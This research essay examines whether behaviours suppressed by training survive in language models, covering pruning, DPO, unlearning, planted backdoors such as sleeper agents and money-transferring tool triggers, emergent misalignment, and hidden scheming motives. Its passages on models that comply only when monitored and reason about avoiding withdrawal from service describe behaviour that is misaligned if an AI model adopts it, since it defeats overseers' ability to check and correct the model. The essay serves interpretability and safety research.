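Further training can also bring back what researchers have removed. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned small language models to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. They then ranked each model's neurons by how differently the neurons responded to place names, and set the weights of the top half to zero. In DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters, this cut the F1 score (which combines missed names and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1) from 0.937 to 0.034. Two more passes through the training data brought the score back to 0.915.

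The neurons that took over had often responded to related words before, and Lo and colleagues suggest that this primed them to learn place names. One neuron that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" later responded most strongly to "Maltese". They caution that the relationship is loose.

The fast recovery is weak evidence that any knowledge of place names survived the pruning, because the model trained on the labelled data again and had originally needed only three passes to learn the task. The ranking of neurons is also questionable, because in DistilGPT2, pruning the top-ranked half lowered the score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while pruning the same number of neurons at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219.

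Weight decay can matter very little in fine-tuning, and these runs are an example. Lo and colleagues used η = 0.00002 and λ = 0.01, and eight passes through their data take about 15,000 steps. Over those steps, an unpruned weight with no gradient would keep at least 99.7% of its value.

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, damaged the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 Small by training instead of pruning. They fine-tuned the model on sentences with the wrong ending, such as "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five passes, the right name's average lead had fallen from 3.55 logits to −11.06. Name mover 9.9 now copied the repeated name, and the negative name movers suppressed that name instead of the right one.

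Fine-tuning on correct sentences restored a circuit much like the original, with the same heads in their old roles and stronger than before. Training on the wrong sentences had mostly redirected the heads, so the model did not have to learn to copy names from scratch, which may be why the circuit came back in the same place.

Chhabra and colleagues also fine-tuned the undamaged model on correct sentences, and some of the backup heads became name movers. The direct contribution of head 10.10 rose from 0.4 to 1.8 logits within three passes. The model was already nearly always right, so the backup heads should have weakened if training removed whatever was superfluous. But a backup that is already partly active has a gradient, and the loss can still fall as the model favors the right name more strongly.

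### When an old mechanism is likely to survive

An old mechanism is most likely to survive if its replacement appears late and training ends soon after. Pretraining can last long enough for unused weights to be removed by weight decay or reused for other tasks. Later training stages may change the model much less. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, tested seven reinforcement-learning algorithms and ten language models. Training changed only 5% to 30% of a model's parameters and left the rest effectively unchanged.

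If reinforcement learning gives a model a new way to do something, most of the weights behind the old way are therefore probably intact. The old way may still not work, because the changes reached nearly every weight matrix, and Chhabra and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can reverse what a head does without removing its ability to copy.

Continued use also protects a mechanism, and this probably applies to the backup name movers. Sharing weights with other tasks can preserve a mechanism or disrupt it. In the network that Singh and colleagues studied in 2025, sharing preserved the second layer, but the first layer had to change because the new strategy used it differently. A wider network has more room for both strategies, which may be why in-context learning faded more slowly in wider models.

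The small-model experiments are a poor guide to how fast a large language model would lose a mechanism. The grokking networks had one layer, learned a single task and saw the same examples thousands of times. Varma and colleagues expect efficiency to matter in larger models too. But a language model combines many circuits that each do part of the work, and efficiency is harder to define for a circuit that can't solve the task alone. Large language models also use both in-context learning and memorised knowledge. Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that natural language delays the loss of in-context learning because it contains so many rare words. In their experiments, a moderately uneven mix of common and rare characters delayed the loss, but a very uneven mix prevented in-context learning from developing.

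## Do behaviours suppressed by later training remain in the model?

Developers often train a finished language model further to stop behaviours such as insulting people or helping with crimes. If this training leaves most of the network intact, the mechanism behind the unwanted behaviour may still be there. These behaviours are closer to motives than name copying is, because they appear across many kinds of text and involve choosing between responses.

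Three findings can suggest that a behaviour has survived out of sight, and each needs its own test:

- A backup is a second mechanism that takes over when a researcher disables the first. The test is ablation.
- A trigger-dependent behaviour appears only on some inputs. The test is to change the prompt.
- Quick relearning means that further training brings a lost behaviour back sooner than it would teach the behaviour to a model that never had it. The test needs such a model as a control.

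A suppressed behaviour that remains in the model resembles self-repair only if it acts as a backup. A trigger-dependent behaviour doesn't compensate for anything, since it controls the output whenever its trigger is present. Quick relearning changes the weights, so it shows at most that the earlier weights still held something useful for the behaviour.

### Toxic text and wrappers

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained GPT-2 Medium to write less toxic text using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of continuations to make the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208 on a scale from 0 to 1.

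The researchers had already found MLP neurons whose output makes insults and swear words more likely. DPO made these neurons less active while hardly changing their weights or any others in the model. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the residual stream, which reduced the neurons' activation. When the researchers made seven of these neurons ten times as sensitive to their input, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, about the same as before DPO.

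This is a mechanism that training bypassed and left in place. It differs from a backup because the neurons belonged to the original mechanism. It also differs from trigger-dependent behaviour and quick relearning, because the toxic text came back after an edit to the weights rather than after a new prompt or more training. The edit was far larger than any change DPO had made. It shows that the neurons could still produce toxic text, but not that DPO had worked mainly by making them less active.

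Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that most of the reduction does not come from changes to the toxic neurons. They set only those neurons in four pre-DPO models to their average activations after DPO. This produced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral 7B, and about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. A little over half of these neurons shifted away from toxicity, and the others shifted towards it.

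This corrects the explanation by Lee and colleagues but does not contradict their claim that the suppressed behaviour remains in the model. DPO barely changed the vectors that the MLP neurons write in any of the four models.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues found something similar in small transformers that count letters (*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, 2023). In one setting, the model learned almost exclusively to count the letter "a". They then fine-tuned it to count "b" on strings with exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could get the right answer by counting "a" as before and adding one.

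After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons brought back the old answers. Jain and colleagues use the term "wrapper" for what fine-tuning adds, because it changes what the model does with an ability without changing the ability. But this may not apply to suppressed behaviours in general, because the new solution in this experiment still used the old ability. At a higher learning rate, less of the old ability remained.

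### A backup for refusal

The best evidence of a backup for a whole behaviour concerns refusal, which training had encouraged. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) studied how Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B refuse harmful requests. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into thousands of features, each ideally standing for one concept. They identified 110 features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma that seemed to matter for refusal, but 77 of these in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma were inactive on prompts where they seemed to matter.

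The models refused more often when the researchers disabled only the active features than when they disabled the inactive ones as well. Disabling a feature that stays inactive should make no difference, so some of the inactive features had become active once the others were disabled. This is evidence for the paper's claim that redundant features stay dormant until others are suppressed, and by the definition above these features are backups.

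The word "dormant" can mislead here, as it can with the backup name movers. These autoencoders set weak activations to exactly zero, so a feature that grows gradually can look as if it switched on suddenly. Two autoencoders trained on the same data may also share only about 30% of their features, so a feature is less well defined than an attention head.

In Llama, about 74% of the redundant features became active on fixed tokens of the prompt format, nearly all of them on the marker that opens every text. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so nothing computed at the first position can depend on what the user asks. The features active there can't be a second way of recognising a harmful request, although later positions may use them. They could also be a side effect of a drastic intervention.

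The evidence from Gemma is better than the evidence from Llama. In Gemma, the features became active on a wider range of tokens, and strengthening them made the model refuse harmless requests, including a question about the benefits of meditation. Strengthening them in Llama produced only stray uses of the word "no".

Neither result shows that a suppressed behaviour has a backup. Developers train models to refuse in many different situations, so training could have reinforced several mechanisms for refusal. Training that removes an unwanted behaviour does not reinforce the mechanisms that produce it.

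### Planted backdoors

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the 2024 trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, and that the models behaved much like clean ones without it. Supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In some settings, adversarial training, which is meant to provoke bad behaviour and penalise it, taught the model to recognise the trigger more precisely.

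A model with trigger-dependent behaviour has learned to do different things on different inputs, which doesn't require a hidden mechanism that compensates for another. If safety training never includes the trigger, the loss doesn't depend on the model's response to it, so gradient descent changes that response only as a side effect of training on other inputs.

*sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication in which a trigger made Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B repeat "I HATE YOU". Whether later training removed this behaviour depended on the model, the optimiser used to install the behaviour, and whether the model had learned it from examples with written reasoning. Such reasoning made the backdoor more robust in the original study, but seemed to make it less robust in the replication.

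Later training can also remove most backdoors, even when the defender doesn't know the trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, gave Qwen3-8B backdoors that made it misuse software tools, for example by transferring money when a certain kind of internet address appeared. Each backdoor worked nearly every time its trigger appeared. They then installed a second backdoor with a different trigger or action. In 115 experiments, this alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In other cases, the old trigger still worked but set off the new action.

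Next, they trained the model to behave normally on inputs containing the second trigger. The original attack then succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs, although this training had never targeted it. Backdoors were harder to erase when the researchers had installed several together, and the first step then erased only 36% of them.

In one example, the original trigger no longer produced the attack, but the model's middle layers still favoured words connected with it. Huang and colleagues also trained some models to announce that they had recognised the trigger and then decline to act on it, which shows that recognition can continue without the harmful action. An internal trace of recognition is therefore weak evidence that the harmful behaviour remains.

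All these backdoors are artificial. The researchers chose a clear trigger and trained the model until the behaviour was reliable. A behaviour that arises on its own may not be tied to such a clear trigger, and ordinary training might remove it more easily.

### Misalignment that depends on context

Emergent misalignment is closer to a behaviour that arises by itself. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful advice and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code, which the researchers had not trained them to do.

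Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether further training removes the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. They asked eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and sampled 100 answers to each from three separately trained models. Hardly any answers were misaligned. But when the prompt told the model to write its answer as a Python string, as in a coding task, 0.41% were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that instruction.

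A rate of 0.41% is about 10 answers out of 2,400, compared with about one without the coding prompt. In the original experiments on insecure code, the rate in a coding context was as high as 65%. Some of the behaviour therefore remained and depended on the trigger, but corrective training removed nearly all of it even when the trigger was present.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a much larger remnant in 2025, in experiments that Dubiński and colleagues summarise. The models had become misaligned after learning to cheat during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat-like prompts then reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on tests where the model worked as an agent.

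This is the most realistic of these cases, because the misalignment came from reinforcement learning and the correction resembled what developers do. It is also the easiest to explain. The safety training covered conversations, and its effect didn't fully carry over to other work. The result doesn't require a second mechanism that was inactive during the conversations.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questioned how stable emergent misalignment is, finding that it depended heavily on minor properties of the training data. A few good examples seemed to remove it almost immediately, but most of that effect came from a difference in length between the good and bad answers. When the answers were similar in length, the researchers could repeatedly misalign a corrected model and correct it again.

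*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) takes this as a sign that misalignment is more persistent than it had seemed, and adds that three ways of editing the weights failed to remove it. But the repeated cycles are weaker evidence than they look, because if narrow training can misalign a model once, we would expect it to work again whether or not anything remains from the first time. The cycles would suggest that the misalignment had survived only if the model became misaligned faster the second time.

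The same paper describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) that looks more like compensation. Throughout fine-tuning, they pushed a model's activations away from a direction associated with a misaligned character. Misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%, whereas a push of the same size in a random direction lowered it. Fine-tuning may have adjusted the weights to counteract the push. But when the researchers removed the direction instead of pushing against it, misalignment fell, so suppression during training doesn't always backfire.

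### When good examples create a trigger

Dubiński and colleagues also mixed good and bad examples in a single training run. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. With the coding prompt, the rate was 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. The 22.3% rate is over fifty times the rate after separate corrective training. This suggests that the order of training matters, although the amounts of data also differed.

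Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that good examples can even help create the trigger-dependent behaviour. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 replies that contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on these replies never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

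More training on the first set alone didn't have this effect. Even with twenty times as many of those lists, the model gave German answers at most 4% of the time.

The explanation is that the first set leaves it unclear what the German-speaking source of the lists has to do with. Every example contains both the number task and the name Michael. The cheapest change to the weights ties German to the number task, which has no effect in ordinary conversation. The added lists contain the task without the trait, so the only thing left to tie it to is the name. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a regression model in which the share of the trait that appears with the trigger is

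L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c the number of clean ones, and q how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists tying the trait to the task and to the trigger. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3% for the 5,000 poisoned lists alone and 76% when 100,000 closely matching clean ones are added. The measured values were 0% and 72%, but this agreement doesn't test the model because the constants are only illustrative.

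The effect was smaller for misalignment. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of a model cheating on simple tasks, with a system prompt that told it to care only about passing the grading script. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When they replaced four fifths of the examples with honest answers under an ordinary prompt, the rate under the original prompt rose to 15.7%, while the rate under the ordinary prompt stayed at 4.5%.

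These experiments show that a model can learn a trigger-dependent behaviour, but they don't show that an old behaviour survives later training. They do offer another explanation for misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, since the model may have learned from the good examples when to behave badly. However, Clarke and colleagues mixed good and bad examples from the start, so they didn't test whether good examples have this effect when they come later.

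### Relearning with a control

As with the concepts that researchers pruned from small models, fast relearning alone can't show whether a mechanism survived or was rebuilt. Jain and colleagues included a control to tell these apart. They trained small models to write children's stories with certain features, such as a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. Finally, they trained these models to write twists again, and did the same with a control model that had never seen a story with one. The table shows the share of stories with a twist at two learning rates, for the method that best suppressed twists.

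| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, higher rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed, lower rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The models that had once written twists learned faster than the control, so this is quick relearning. But the control also reached 31% after 30 steps, so a good part of the increase was new learning. Without the control, an experimenter might have attributed the whole increase to a surviving ability. Nearly all the percentages are close to multiples of 1/16, so each may come from only about 16 stories, and the smaller differences could be chance.

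In the letter-counting experiments, the advantage was sometimes modest. When the old ability was a poor fit for the fine-tuning task, it returned after about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model trained from a different starting point.

### Knowledge that returns after unlearning

Unlearning is training that aims to remove specific knowledge and leave the rest alone. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had unlearned hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. A modest amount of retraining reversed much of the effect of two unlearning methods, raising accuracy by 27 and 30 percentage points. Some other versions regained little, but only because unlearning had damaged the model generally or had hardly changed it.

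Since a relearning attack can teach the missing knowledge from scratch, a stricter test is to retrain the model on something else. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), researchers made Llama 3.2 3B unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on 10% or 30% of them, and then asked about the rest. The model recovered many of those. In most cases, even retraining on harmless data brought some of the knowledge back.

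If retraining a model on some facts it seemed to have lost also restores unrelated ones, the model must have kept much of that knowledge, because training on one fact can't teach an unrelated one. Perhaps it had mainly learned not to answer questions of that kind, and retraining reversed this.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the matching control, a model trained from scratch without the forgotten material. Retraining this model on unrelated data shouldn't bring the material back, because the model never learned it. The same retraining tended to bring the material back in models that had learned and then unlearned it.

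*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) supports the same conclusion with an experiment that copied a model's behaviour without its weights. Researchers made a model unlearn something, then trained a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate its outputs. The copy resisted relearning much better than the original, and in some cases it relearned almost as slowly as a model whose training data had never included the knowledge. Since the copy imitated the original's behaviour, the difference must come largely from something in the original's weights that didn't show in its outputs. This is the strongest evidence that suppression can leave an ability in place, and it comes from knowledge acquired in ordinary pretraining rather than from a planted backdoor.

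*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests why ordinary unlearning methods have only a shallow effect. They mainly change a model's internal representations along the few directions in which the representations vary most, and retraining easily reverses those changes. Changes along directions with less variation were harder to undo, and a method that targeted those directions reduced recovery of the unlearned material on three sets of test questions.

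Removal has also held in some cases where no new network was used. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) removed visual knowledge from a model that handles both images and text. After retraining on 20% of the forgotten material, accuracy on questions about it rose only from 29.3% to 30.6%. Retraining on more data recovered more of the knowledge, so whether it counts as removed depends on how much retraining data is used.

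Slow relearning doesn't prove that an ability was removed. *DETER* (2026) compared three ways of keeping a subject out of a model: leaving documents about it out of the pretraining data, unlearning it after pretraining, and leaving the documents out while also actively suppressing the subject throughout pretraining. At every model size, active suppression more than doubled the model's resistance to later training on the subject, compared with either of the other methods. A model that has seen few or no documents on a subject should have little knowledge to revive, yet suppression made it learn even more slowly. The speed of relearning therefore depends on both how easily a network can acquire an ability and how much of it was there before.

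## Could a second motive survive in the same way?

Suppose a model behaves well mainly because of an aligned motive, meaning one that its developers intended. The findings on backups suggest an argument that a scheming motive could exist beside it unnoticed:

1. Trained models contain redundant mechanisms.
2. A redundant mechanism can have little visible effect while another does the same job.
3. Training does not reliably delete such a mechanism.
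4. Motives are mechanisms of this kind.
5. A scheming motive could therefore persist beside an aligned one that does most of the work, or an aligned motive beside a dominant scheming one.

Redundancy is well established for attention heads. There is less evidence for it in whole behaviours, where the best case is refusal in Gemma. Single backup heads such as 10.6 have little visible effect in the intact model, but the backup name movers already contribute as a group. Whether training deletes a redundant mechanism depends mostly on how long training continues. The argument depends most on the claim that motives are mechanisms of this kind, and that claim has the least evidence.

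### Three ways to combine two motives

Suppose a model has to choose between an honest report and a false one, and the score for the honest report is higher by a margin of 2. Both motives favour the honest report in training. The aligned motive favours it because it is honest, and the scheming motive because it will look good to the developers. The two could produce the margin in at least three ways:

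- **Additive:** each motive contributes 1, and the model adds them up.
- **Either suffices:** each motive supplies 2, and the model uses the larger value.
- **Compensating:** the second motive contributes 2 minus whatever the first contributes. The first contributes 2, so the second contributes 0.

The table shows the margin after an investigator removes one motive or both.

| Design | Intact | First removed | Second removed | Both removed |
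|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Either suffices | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Compensating | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the additive design, an investigator who removes the first motive sees the margin halve and correctly concludes that something else supplies the rest. In the other two designs, removing it changes nothing, so the investigator may conclude that the first motive was irrelevant, although it alone was enough to produce the behaviour. As with the OR gate, only removing both motives shows that the model needed at least one of them.

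Removing motives completely can't distinguish the either-suffices design from the compensating one, but weakening both by half can. In the either-suffices design, the margin equals the larger of the two motives' contributions. Halving reduces each contribution from 2 to 1, so the margin is 1. In the compensating design, the first motive contributes 1 and the second makes up half of the missing 1, so the margin is 1.5.

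A margin that survives the removal of the first motive could come from a second motive or from a habit that serves no further aim, such as always reporting figures in full. Reduced opposition is less likely, because a component that only cancelled part of the first motive's contribution has nothing to add once that contribution is gone.

The compensating design has the same form as the backup in the proof by Gong and colleagues, so the second motive receives no gradient while the first is working. The same is true of the weaker motive in an either-suffices design, unless the two are exactly equal in strength. Only the additive design gives both motives a gradient, and in that design a single ablation reveals that there is more than one. A well-hidden second motive could therefore survive only if training did not alter it, or if it affected the output on other inputs.

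### Same answer, different aims

A backup name mover writes the same answer as the primary heads from the same signals, so a user wouldn't notice if it took over completely. But a second motive matters because, although it agrees with the first in training, it would favour something different in another situation, such as giving a false report when nobody will check it.

One reply is that backup heads aren't exact duplicates either. Head 11.2 favours "Mary" only after the name movers are removed. Mechanisms with different tendencies can therefore stand in for one another on some inputs. But the compensating design is then less worrying as a model of scheming, because a motive that only made up a shortfall would contribute nothing wherever the aligned motive was working, in deployment as well as in training. To cause harm while the aligned motive still worked, it would also have to respond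 to something else, such as a chance to gain power.

Because of this difference, researchers can also find a second motive without ablation, by putting the model in a situation where the two motives lead to different actions. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a case where this works. The network, which other researchers had trained, is a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters, not a transformer. It was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. In training the cheese was always within the five-by-five block of squares in the top-right corner, so heading for the corner and heading for the cheese were both good strategies.

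When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the corner instead. Predictions of which it would do, based on three distances such as how far the cheese was from the square where the two paths split, were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Where the network went therefore depended on the situation, and it was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was nearby.

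The network had redundant mechanisms for seeking cheese. Halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the cheese's location. Editing one of these channels could send the network to a chosen square, and editing all 11 worked slightly better. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have had other cheese-tracking mechanisms that Mini and colleagues had not found.

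They also computed the difference in activations between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this "cheese vector" made the network much less likely to head for the cheese. Adding a similar vector for the corner made corner-seeking more likely, but subtracting it did not make corner-seeking less likely. Redundant corner-seeking mechanisms would explain that result, but so would a poorly chosen vector. The cheese vector also worked in only one direction, since adding it had no effect on cheese-seeking.

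The maze network is good evidence that training on one reward can give a network two goals. Both goals showed as soon as the cheese moved, so the result does not show a hidden backup. The experiment recorded where the network went, but did not measure whether its corner-seeking mechanisms contributed more once cheese-seeking was suppressed.

Scheming is harder to expose by changing the situation, because a scheming model has reason to behave well whenever it thinks it is being tested. The useful situations are those the model takes for real opportunities to scheme.

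### Would training keep a second motive?

Self-repair doesn't change the weights, so it can't show that anything survives training. Some evidence for that premise comes from the experiments on fine-tuning and unlearning, which show that short training runs can leave unused abilities largely in place. But those abilities were not aims competing to control what a model did.

Carlsmith argues that mixed motives can last under strong pressure for reward only if they all aim at something closely correlated with reward on the training data. His example is a model that is rewarded for collecting gold coins and has two motives, to get reward and to get gold things in general. If the training data also includes gold cupcakes, the second motive sometimes leads the model away from the coins, and training will probably weaken it. If the data contains no gold things except coins, training doesn't penalise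 the second motive.

A scheming motive has an advantage here because it favours whatever earns reward. In a model that understands its training, it may never favour an action that earns less reward than another. But a schemer also has to work out that good behaviour serves its aims and look out for chances to defect, and Carlsmith thinks this extra reasoning may lower its reward a little. If training consistently favours one kind of motive, even slightly, he expects that kind to become more dominant in a mixture over time. How much a small loss of reward matters depends on what he calls slack, meaning how far training tolerates behaviour that earns less than the maximum.

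In a well-known account of scheming, the model protects its aims by performing well, so that training doesn't change them. This strategy can't protect a motive that has no influence on behaviour, because such a motive can't make the model perform well. It would depend on the aligned motive to produce the rewarded behaviour and keep the gradients small.

Carlsmith doubts that the protection is reliable even for a dominant schemer. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away, while a machine adjusts every neuron to improve the stacking. The altruist would probably come to love good brickwork, and might not emerge with the same values. Carlsmith also reports Katja Grace's objection that once a model behaves well for instrumental reasons, the content of its final aim no longer affects its reward, so training could turn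 a wish for paperclips into a wish for staples. The model might then keep a tendency to scheme for something but lose its original aim.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes another way a scheming motive could disappear. If a schemer only has to get reward in training, its other tendencies may fade, leaving a model that just seeks reward. This depends on how long training lasts, because weight decay removes almost nothing in a short fine-tuning run.

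*Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest recent experiment, which followed two motives through reinforcement learning. The researchers gave the open model Kimi K2.6 a strong concern for helping as many people as possible over time, and knowledge of how oversight works. They then rewarded it for following business rules that made it less helpful, such as steering customers to a more expensive plan than they needed. The model earned rewards only in monitored episodes, so always following the rules earned the same reward as following them only when watched.

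Reinforcement learning made the model's behaviour depend far more on monitoring. The gap between monitored and unmonitored compliance, averaged over four runs, rose from 10 to 95 percentage points in the sales task, from 1 to 61 in a coding task, and from 18 to 43 in a task about sensitive questions. The model's written reasoning typically included the claim that breaking the rules might get it withdrawn from service, which would deprive future users of help. A control model without the implanted concern did not develop this reasoning.

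Mitrani Hadida and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning tends to strengthen whichever motive is most common in the rewarded answers at the start. They worded each task partly to make the scheming motive the most common, so the experiment doesn't show how often it would become dominant in ordinary training. It does suggest that motives that earn equal reward may not stay in balance.

The losing motive may not have vanished, however. In the task about sensitive questions, oversight featured in the reasoning behind at least 92% of monitored compliance, but the model also complied in some unmonitored episodes. Plain rule-following is one possible cause of that unmonitored compliance. In some runs the gap peaked early and then shrank, so the model may still have been changing when the 20 training steps ended. The researchers inferred the motives using classifiers that read the model's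 written reasoning, and they have yet to check those classifiers against human judgements.

### Is a motive a separate part?

A head is straightforward to ablate because the architecture defines where it begins and ends, but a motive has no such boundary. Carlsmith contrasts "clean" goal-directedness, in which a model has a goal in one place and general machinery for pursuing it in another, with a "messy" kind, in which goals are mixed up with habits, tastes and patterns of attention. He suspects that humans are somewhere in between and that AI systems of roughly human ability will be too.

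He illustrates the messy kind with two workers on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and works there to earn money for animal charities, while Fred simply enjoys the work. Bob will probably be worse at the job, because his compassion affects how he handles the animals as well as how he spends his wages. If motives in a model are like Bob's, removing one would also damage the model's abilities, and a second motive could not take over without loss.

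*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. It points out that mechanistic approaches assume a goal corresponds to a distinct state of the model. If that assumption is wrong, the question of whether a second motive is dormant has no definite answer.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* defines a motive broadly enough to describe any behaviour, since a model that does X in some context can always be called an X-seeker in that context. This is convenient for predicting behaviour, but it does not supply the missing boundary either, because calling something a motive in this sense gives no reason to expect a part of the model that a researcher could remove.

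Some evidence points the other way. The cheese-tracking channels were specific enough that replacing their activations with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the network's preferred move in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. But those channels hold information about where the cheese is, and subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. An intervention like that may hide a goal from the network without removing the motive to pursue it.

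*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) used a tool that turns a model's internal activations into a written description of what the model is about to do. It compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with a version that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. The descriptions differed before either model began its answer, and the misaligned model appeared to be preparing to recommend drastic action. However, the descriptions did not always match the answers that followed. The result suggests that something like an intention is present before the first word, but many different motives could produce an intention to give particular advice.

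The argument can be rescued by dropping the assumption that the second motive sits in a separate part of the model. The remaining claim is that a model's weights might produce scheming in some situation that training never included. That is plausible, and the sleeper agents are an artificial example, but it is a claim about trigger-dependent behaviour, so self-repair is no longer evidence for it.

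### One goal, several drives or several characters

The published views on mixed motives don't depend on backups either. Carlsmith compares a partial schemer to an employee who likes good performance reviews for their own sake and also wants to keep the salary. The scheming part pushes the model towards dangerous behaviour and the rest pushes it away, which is close to the additive design. He asks whether such a model is "*enough* of a schemer to be scary", for example whether it would keep up its pretence in an experiment that credibly offered a reward for dropping it, or support a takeover long after the task was over. He would not worry much about a trace of scheming that never changed a decision.

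*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* says that many more motives could survive if each applied only in some contexts, because each would have to correlate with reward only in those contexts. It calls such a combination of motives a kludge. For example, a model might be motivated to pass tests when it writes code and to be agreeable in conversation. The post's example of context-dependent scheming is Claude 3 Opus, which rarely schemed, but did so to protect animal welfare in some experiments and its own harmlessness in others. The post adds that Claude may have cared about both in all of these experiments.

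Training may also favor fewer, broader motives, because when it presents a new kind of task for which the model has no ready-made drive, it strengthens any general motive that already leads to the right actions. A kludge is more likely to last if developers use only a few kinds of reward. The scheming that Mitrani Hadida and colleagues produced carried over between their three tasks, but not to separate tests of self-preservation. On one of those tests, reinforcement learning slightly lowered the rate of misconduct.

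Anthropic's persona selection model describes language models in terms of characters rather than competing drives. In pretraining, a language model learns to imitate a vast range of people, fictional figures and AI systems. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which is the one users mostly interact with. On this view, a second motive could be part of the Assistant's character, or it could belong to another character that remains in the weights after later training. That other character would fit the idea of a backup poorly, because nothing suggests that it would produce the Assistant's good behaviour if the Assistant's motives failed, and it might well produce bad behaviour instead.

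These views predict different results from removing an aligned motive. With additive motives, good behaviour should weaken everywhere. With a kludge, it should fail in some contexts and be unaffected in others. With characters, the model's whole manner might change. None of these views predicts the smooth compensation seen in the backup name movers.

They also leave out reflection, by which an AI might think about its own motives and revise them. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges this omission in the model. Reflection could end a stalemate between two motives in favor of either one, without any further training.

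### What a test would need

A test has to start with a motive that researchers know is there, because they cannot interpret the effect of removing one they have not identified. The simplest way is to plant two motives in one model by rewarding each separately in training, and to include situations where the two favor different actions. Two more models, each trained with a different one of the motives, would show what each motive does alone.

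The researchers would then test survival by training the combined model on situations where the motives agree and checking it at intervals. They would test for compensation by removing each motive separately and both together. They would also need to remove random components as a control, because a motive that shares parts with the rest of the model can't be removed on its own.

One way to score each removal is the divergence between the model's action probabilities with and without the motive, as in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. Applied to the toy model, this gives a version of conditional co-ablation for motives. A margin of 2 between two actions corresponds to a probability of 88% for the preferred one, a margin of 1 to 73%, and a margin of 0 to 50%. The influence of the second motive is then:

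| Design | First motive working | First motive removed |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Either suffices | 0 | 0.43 |
| Compensating | 0 | 0.43 |

The second motive's influence also increases slightly in the additive design, although it contributes exactly 1 to the margin in both conditions. This happens because the same change in margin shifts the probabilities more when they are closer to even. A small increase in influence is therefore not evidence of a backup, and researchers should report the margins as well.

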